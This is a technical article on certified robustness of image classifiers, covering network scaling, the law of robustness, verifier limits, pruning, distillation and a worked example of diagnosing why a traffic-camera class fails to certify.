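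On all 1,000 classes at 36/255, the LipNeXt network with 1 billion parameters reached 40.3% and the one with 2 billion reached 41.2%. An earlier design with 86 million parameters reached 37.6% without generated images and 40.7% with them. With generated images, it therefore scored slightly higher than the 1-billion-parameter LipNeXt with less than a tenth of the parameters, although the designs differ in other ways.

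On CIFAR-10, which has far fewer training images, the benefit of size depended on the radius and on generated data.

| LipNeXt parameters | Generated images | Clean (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) | At 72/255 (%) | At 108/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| 256 million | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
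| 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without generated images, quadrupling the parameters raised certified accuracy by 2.0 points at the smallest radius but lowered it by 2.6 points at the largest. When Hu and colleagues enlarged the network further, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell. They don't report how far it fell, but they attribute the drop to robust overfitting on a small dataset. With generated images, doubling the parameters from 256 million to 512 million raised certified accuracy at all three radii.

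This fits Prach and Lampert's expectation that a larger network can help when the training set is larger. Overfitting is a plausible explanation for the fall, but Hu and colleagues do not report certified accuracy on the training images, which would test it. Neither they nor Altstidl and colleagues break down the gains from larger networks by class, so a weak class could gain much less than the average.

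### The law of robustness

The main theoretical argument for larger networks comes from Bubeck and Sellke's *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). Fitting n training examples usually takes about n parameters, but they proved that fitting them smoothly can take about n × d, where d is the number of input values.

The theorem concerns functions with p parameters that predict a number y between −1 and 1 from an input x. It makes three assumptions:

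- A small change in the parameters changes the function only slightly, and no parameter is larger than some polynomial in n and d.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. This means that if a function's Lipschitz constant (the fastest rate at which its output can change) is L, the chance that its output differs from its average by t or more is at most 2e^(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c.
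- The labels are noisy, so the average variance of y for a given x, written σ², is above zero.

With high probability over the n independent training examples, every function in the class whose mean squared training error is at most σ² − γ then has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

(γ/σ) · √(nd/p),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here γ is how far the training error lies below the noise level.

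The proof is easiest to follow with random labels of +1 and −1. By isoperimetry, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L is close to its average on nearly all inputs, so it rarely produces both labels. The chance that any given function of this kind fits all n examples is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A class with p parameters contains roughly e^p functions that differ noticeably. For at least one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the data, p must be at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p).

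The formula also shows why more data may require a larger network. If p stays fixed and n quadruples, the lower limit on L doubles. L cannot exceed 1 in a 1-Lipschitz network, so the network may become unable to fit the larger training set closely.

The law is hard to turn into a recommended network size. For CIFAR-10, n × d is 154 million if d is the full 3,072 input values, but 1.4 million with Prach and Lampert's estimate of 28 effective dimensions. Bubeck and Sellke speculate, based on 14 million images, that robust ImageNet models need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. The usual ImageNet training set has about 1.3 million images, which would reduce the estimate to between 1 and 10 billion. The largest LipNeXt is at the lower end of that range.

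### Why the law does not predict certified accuracy

The law sets a minimum network size for fitting noisy training data smoothly. It does not guarantee that a network of that size will be robust on new images, and Bubeck and Sellke describe the connection as an open problem.

A result in *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows why a smooth function that fits its training data can still have a higher robust error on new data. Suppose the noise level σ² is 0.04, and a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a training error of 0.01. A perturbation of length 0.05 can move the function's output by at most 0.05, so its robust training error is at most (0.1 + 0.05)² = 0.0225. On new data, no function can have an expected error below 0.04 because the labels are noisy, so the expected robust error is also at least 0.04.

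The law also concerns the Lipschitz constant over the whole input space, while a certificate covers only one ε-ball, so a network can change quickly in one region and still be provably robust at an image elsewhere. The factor d is uncertain too, because *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that on general distributions, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough.

### Evidence from existing vision models

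*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. On average, a model ten times as large reduced the success rate of attacks by 13.4%, while ten times as much training data reduced it by only 3.2%.

These figures do not apply to certified robustness, because the tests included random perturbations, masks, image corruptions and changes of style, and none of them proves that every image in an ε-ball keeps its label. A larger model can resist more of these changes without becoming easier to certify. The models also differed in how they were trained, and some trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on much larger collections. Even the smallest dataset was 24 times the size of CIFAR-10, so the study provides little evidence about classes with a few hundred examples.

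### Why larger networks are harder to verify

Certifying a 1-Lipschitz network takes one forward pass, whatever the network's size. When certification uses bound propagation with branch and bound, a larger network can loosen the bounds and lengthen the search.

Interval bounds get looser as a network gets wider because the verifier adds up the worst case for every input to a neuron. Suppose a neuron has k inputs with equally wide intervals, and its weights are typically about 1/√k in size, as is common before training. The absolute weights then add up to about √k, so the output interval is about 10 times as wide as each input interval for k = 100 and 20 times as wide for k = 400. After three such layers, the factors are about 1,000 and 8,000 if the ReLU neurons between them do not narrow the intervals. The real outputs vary much less because positive and negative contributions partly cancel.

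A ReLU neuron is unstable if the interval for its input includes zero, which is more likely when intervals are wider. The verifier may have to split each unstable neuron into two cases, so in the worst case 20 of them give about a million cases, and 40 give about a trillion. Memory also limits the size of network that can be verified. Li, Chen and colleagues report in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness Of Neural Networks?* that the largest network they could verify completely on a 24 GB graphics card had 6.7 million parameters. The largest LipNeXt has about 300 times as many.

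Certified training counteracts the loosening by penalising wide intervals, but wider networks can still be harder to verify. The verifier timed out more often on Kaulen's wide CIFAR-10 network than on the standard one, so it was unclear which was more robust. Even a clear result would not have established whether width helps certified training in general, because the comparison used only one network of each width.

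### Removing weights from a trained network

Pruning removes weights or whole neurons from a network, usually those that seem to matter least. Li, Chen and colleagues tested whether pruning makes networks easier to certify. In their standard method, they trained the network, removed the smallest 20% of its remaining convolutional weights, reset the others to their starting values and trained again, repeating this 16 times. They then gave a complete verifier up to 300 seconds for each of 200 test images. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255.

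| Training | Weights kept (%) | Clean (%) | Correct under attack (%) | Certified (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 100 | 82.4 | 68.6 | 1.5 | 279 |
| Adversarial | 3 | 62.2 | 55.4 | 23.5 | 135 |
| Certified | 100 | 54.1 | Not reported | 43.0 | 6.7 |
| Certified | 13 | 61.0 | Not reported | 50.1 | 6.7 |

After adversarial training, pruning lowered accuracy under attack by 13 points but raised certified accuracy by 22. The pruned network was probably robust on fewer images, but the verifier could prove robustness for far more of them. The share of unstable neurons generally fell as pruning continued. It can fall too low, since a network whose neurons are all stable behaves like a linear function within the ε-ball and cannot fit complicated classes.

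With certified training, pruning raised both clean and certified accuracy by about 7 points, possibly because tighter bounds reduce the penalty in the training loss and leave the network freer to fit the images. At a radius of 8/255, the same method raised certified accuracy by only 0.5 points. Adding a penalty for unstable neurons increased the gain to 2.2 points.

These gains are probably somewhat too high, because Li, Chen and colleagues chose the best pruned network using the same 200 images on which they report its results. They averaged the certified-training results over five seeds but ran adversarial training only once. They also acknowledge that much larger networks in other work do better. Kaulen's standard-width network, for instance, certifies 66% of images at the same radius. Pruning can therefore improve a given network, but these experiments do not show that small networks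 are best.

Removing whole channels, which makes the network narrower, gave smaller gains in most cases but saved more computation. After certified training, verification time roughly halved each time about 30% of the channels were removed. *VNN* (2023) describes a method that removes weights while requiring the network to stay robust. By its measure, the resulting networks were up to 46 times as easy to verify on MNIST as networks pruned by weight size alone.

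A pruned network can also sometimes help certify the original. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) proves that a certificate for the pruned network carries over if its margin is large enough. For example, if no class score differs between the two networks by more than 0.1 anywhere in the ε-ball, their margins differ by at most 0.2. If the pruned network's margin is provably at least 0.25, the original's is then at least 0.05, and the image is certified. The limit on the score differences must also be proven over the whole ball, so this approach saves work only if that is easier than certifying the original network.

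## Deciding what to change when a class fails to certify

More data, a larger network and a stronger verifier each help with only some failures. Before choosing one, it makes sense to find out why the class fails, starting with the tests that need no retraining.

### Sorting the failures

The first step is to count the class's misclassified, falsified and unknown test images. Only the unknown images can be certified without changing the network, so a stronger verifier could certify at most that many more.

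A longer time limit or a different verifier may resolve some unknowns. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built 225 problems in which the network is robust by construction, and gave five verifiers up to 600 seconds for each problem. On 14 problems with linked pairs of neurons, PyRAT proved all 14, α,β-CROWN proved 13 and Marabou proved 2. On 31 problems with little room between the radius and the nearest adversarial example, NeuralSAT proved 27, while PyRAT and α,β-CROWN proved 19 each. The winner of a competition is therefore not always the best verifier for a particular network.

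A verifier can be wrong both when it reports an adversarial example and when it certifies an image as robust. When the radius was 99.9% of the largest robust one, several verifiers reported adversarial examples that did not exist. A tester can catch such errors by running the network on each reported example and checking that it lies inside the ε-ball. Brau and colleagues describe a faulty certifier that declared a network robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than the certifier had left uncertified. A single successful attack within the certified radius of an image proves that the certifier is faulty.

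Comparing the smallest margin an attack can reach with the verifier's lower bound helps explain the remaining unknowns. If the attack reduces the margin to 0.02 and the bound is −0.01, the image is close to the decision boundary, and more data might widen its margin. If the attack leaves a margin of 2 and the bound is −40, loose bounds are the likelier cause, and certified training is a more direct remedy. Troxell and colleagues use a similar measure to explain timeouts. On 16 problems from an MNIST benchmark, the gap between the smallest margin they sampled and the interval bound was at least 200,000 times that margin.

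### Comparing training and test images

The next step is to measure certified accuracy on a random sample of the class's unaugmented training images, using the same ε, verifier and time limit as for the test images.

High certified accuracy on training images but low certified accuracy on test images, as with the cats discussed earlier, suggests that more varied examples could help. Adversarial training shows the same pattern. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports a gap of nearly 60 points between robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 training and test images. With more generated images, robust accuracy fell on the training images and rose on the test images, so lower training accuracy after adding data is not a bad sign.

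If certified accuracy is low on both, the network may have too little capacity, the training method may be unsuitable, or ε may be too large for the class. The network may lack capacity even if there are few unknowns. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) shows in a simple example that a network that is too small may fit the data poorly instead of leaving many robust images without a certificate.

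Underfitting caused by short training can look like a lack of capacity. Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, wrote that fitting the training data generally seemed harder for such networks than generalising. Hu and colleagues (2023) noted that leading Lipschitz networks tended to underfit. But the networks that Prach and Lampert trained in 2024 fit CIFAR-10 robustly after long training without augmentation. Training the existing network this way is a sensible test before enlarging it.

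If certified accuracy on the training images stays low, testing the remaining explanations requires separate runs, each changing only the network size, the training method or ε. If only a smaller ε helps, the class may overlap with another at the original radius, the kind of limit Zhang and Sun tried to calculate. But the type of network can also be responsible. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, Melis and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 40.4% for SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz design, and 35.8% for their own ReLU network, so the images cannot explain the ReLU network's whole shortfall.

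### Retraining on part of the class

A large gap in certified accuracy between the class's training and test images suggests that more data could help, but not how much. One can estimate the benefit with a smaller version of the removal experiment, retraining separately on a quarter, half and all of the class's images while leaving the other classes unchanged. When images are removed, giving the remaining ones more weight keeps the class's share of the loss constant.

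*Pay attention to your loss* (2021) describes a similar test on a whole dataset. A 1-Lipschitz network design was trained on 2%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of CIFAR-10, with a new random subset each time and several loss settings. The paper proves that the training and test losses converge as the training set grows, but not how quickly, and suggests that the speed will depend on the loss settings. A curve showing the effect of training-set size with one loss may therefore be a poor predictor of the effect with another.

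The last doubling of the training data is the most informative. A class whose certified accuracy goes from 40% to 48% to 55% is still improving, while one that goes from 48% to 54% to 55% has almost levelled off.

A flat curve suggests only that adding more images of the same kind would have little effect. If the class consists of video frames of a few vehicles, removing half the frames removes little variety, so the curve can be flat even though the class lacks coverage. A flat curve together with a large gap between training and test images is a reason to look for near-copies, and then to try images from new places.

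### The training method as a rival explanation

A better training method may raise certified accuracy on the same images, even when the gap between training and test images is large. When Altstidl and colleagues trained SortNet on real images alone, adding dropout raised certified accuracy from 37.4% to 39.7%. This 2.3-point gain was more than half the 4.1 points they gained by adding 1 million generated images without dropout.

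The effect can be much larger. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, Melis and colleagues list certified accuracies of 56.0% for training with interval bound propagation alone and 65.1% for their own method, which also uses distillation to learn from the adversarially trained teacher described earlier. The teacher trained on the same images, so the nine-point gain required no new data. At 8/255, the two methods differed by only 0.6 points.

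*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) isolated the effect of distillation by adding it to an existing certified training method. The student learned to keep the values in its last hidden layer close to the teacher's, even for perturbed images. The table gives certified accuracy averaged over six runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Images and ℓ∞ radius | Without distillation (%) | With distillation (%) |
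|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 63.51 ± 0.25 | 64.43 ± 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.89 ± 0.39 | 35.05 ± 0.50 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.45 ± 0.24 | 27.61 ± 0.21 |
| ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 13.56 ± 0.15 | 14.12 ± 0.19 |

Distillation added between 0.6 and 1.2 points at the smaller radii and made no clear difference at 8/255. At 2/255, with up to 600 seconds per image, the verifier certified 1.2% of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images for the teacher and 64.4% for the student.

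The narrow intervals imply a standard deviation between runs of at most about half a point. Le and Cao measured 5 to 29 points for ordinary training, so certified training may depend much less on the seed. A single class will still vary more than the average.

Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. Melis and colleagues trained their distillation method and De Palma's in the same setup, and certified 65.2% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 with theirs and 59.8% with De Palma's. De Palma's own network reached 64.6%, and Melis and colleagues consider the teacher the main remaining difference. A poorly matched teacher may therefore lower certified accuracy by about five percentage points, as much as Prach and Lampert gained from doubling the training set.

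### Veriphi

The better training method can also depend on the dataset. *Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) compared certified training by interval bound propagation with adversarial training, running a verifier on 512 test images at each ℓ∞ radius with a limit of 60 seconds per image. The table gives the percentages the paper reports as verified at some of these radii.

| Dataset | Test radius | Ordinary training (%) | Certified training (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
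|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 3 | 18 | 30 |
| MNIST | 0.04 | 0 | 47 | 43 |
| MNIST | 0.08 | 0 | 78 | 65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 82 | 78 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.004 | 13 | 10 | 80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0 | 0 | 58 |

Certified training did better on MNIST at radii of 0.04 and above, while adversarial training did better on CIFAR-10 at every radius. The percentages are not comparable between the datasets because the 94% on CIFAR-10 is for a radius of about a quarter of one brightness step, and the 78% for certified training on MNIST is for a radius 80 times as large. On CIFAR-10, only the last row is close to the usual test radius of 2/255.

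Some of the figures also can't be certified accuracies of a single network. On MNIST, the verified share rises with the radius, but a network that is robust on an image at radius 0.08 is also robust on it at 0.01. A certified accuracy of 94% on CIFAR-10 would require a clean accuracy of at least 94%, which Deshmukh and colleagues do not report. De Palma's teacher network, adversarially trained at the same radius of 8/255, has a clean accuracy of only 78%. The percentages may include stable but wrong predictions, or leave out misclassified images.

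The training radii are another problem. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial network was trained with a radius of 8/255 and the certified one with 2/255, which could explain part of the difference. For the certified MNIST network, the paper gives a training radius of 1/255, but the download page, Hugging Face's *TRM MNIST IBP (ε=0.15)*, gives 0.15, about 38 times as large.

Deshmukh and colleagues suggest that interval bounds fail on CIFAR-10 because its images have more input values, though they note the images are also more complex. Neither property rules out certified training, since Melis and colleagues' list includes a 56% result for the same kind of training at 2/255. *Veriphi* is therefore a good reason to compare methods on one's own data, but weak evidence for choosing adversarial training on complex images.

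### A worked case

In this invented example, a team has a traffic-camera classifier with low certified accuracy on delivery vans, a class with 2,000 training images. Of 100 test images of vans, the verifier certifies 55. The network misclassifies 12 of the others. Another 18 have adversarial examples, and the verifier returns "unknown" for the remaining 15.

A perfect verifier could certify at most 70 of these images. When the team gives the verifier ten times as long on the 15 unknown images, the verifier certifies 3, finds adversarial examples for 5 and leaves 7 undecided. This brings the class to 58 verified, 12 misclassified, 23 falsified and 7 unknown images. The team keeps the longer limit for all later tests.

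The verifier certifies 91 of 100 training images of vans. Even if all 7 unknown test images were robust, the test figure would be only 65%, which is 26 points lower. The gap is too large to be explained by the choice of images, so the network is much less robust on new vans than on the ones it was trained on.

The team then trains five networks on each of three random fractions of the van images. Average certified accuracy on the test vans rises from 46% with 500 images to 52% with 1,000 and 58% with all 2,000, without levelling off. Accuracy among networks trained on the same number of images has a standard deviation of 2 points, so chance differences between seeds are unlikely to explain the 6-point gains.

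Finally, the team trains five networks on all 2,000 images with distillation. The networks average 59%, a gain of 1 point with a 95% interval from about −2 to 4. If the trend continues, another 2,000 photographs should add about 6 points. The team therefore decides to collect them, choosing streets and van models that the training set lacks.

If distillation had raised the average to 65% in the last test, the team would have adopted it first, because it would have matched the gain expected from the new photographs with no need to collect any.

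### What each remedy costs

The table compares measured gains in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The rows for generated images, longer training and a larger network all use GloroNet at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. The other rows use different networks, and the last two use the ℓ∞ norm, so the gains give only a rough idea of scale.

| Remedy | Main cost | Gain (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling the real images | Collecting and labelling as many images as already exist | About 5 | Prach and Lampert |
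| Adding 1 million generated images | Training and running a diffusion model | 2.8 | Altstidl and colleagues |
| Training three times as long | Three times the computation | 0.1 | Altstidl and colleagues |
| Enlarging the network | About 12 times as many weights in the main layers | 1.1 | Altstidl and colleagues |
| Changing the training method | Training a teacher and tuning the new method | 9.1 at 2/255, 0.6 at 8/255 | Melis and colleagues |
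| Lowering ε from 8/255 to 2/255 and retraining | A guarantee for perturbations only a quarter as large | 29.2 | Melis and colleagues |

Collecting more images is easiest for a single rare class. Doubling a class of 200 images takes 200 new photographs, while doubling the whole CIFAR-10 training set takes 50,000.

Adding generated images takes little computation if a suitable diffusion model already exists. Altstidl and colleagues ran each of their experiments on a single graphics card. But increasing generated data and computation together soon becomes impractical. Brau and colleagues note that the CIFAR-10 network with 74% empirical robustness took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. The scaling law behind that result predicts that reaching about 90% would take around 10³⁰, a billion times as many.

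Longer training is easy to try and does not slow the finished network. A larger network needs more computation for every prediction, and it may also be harder to verify if certification relies on bound propagation. The two-by-two comparison of data and network size can show whether a larger network is worth these drawbacks.

Lowering ε gives the largest gain in the table, but the certificate then guarantees robustness only within a smaller radius. This is a reasonable choice if that radius still covers the perturbations that matter in use. Otherwise, the certified percentage rises without showing that the class is robust to those perturbations. If ε is lowered only during training, testing at the original radius can still show whether the class improved.

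### Common mistakes

Several mistakes can make a remedy look better than it is:

- The team trains one network before the change and one after it. If more runs with new seeds scatter by as much as the reported gain, that gain may be luck.
- The team counts augmented copies as coverage. Ten crops of each of 200 vans make 2,000 images but still show only 200 vans. The training set grows, but the distance from new test vans to their nearest training image hardly changes.
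- One class improves at another's expense. Certified accuracy rises for vans and falls for a similar class, such as ambulances, while the overall figure barely moves. Reporting every class before and after the change makes this visible.
- The test images resemble the new training images. If both come from the same camera on the same day, the network may be certified on vans that it has almost seen before. The gain then shrinks or disappears on vans from other cameras. Assigning whole cameras or vehicles to either training or testing, before collecting anything, prevents this.
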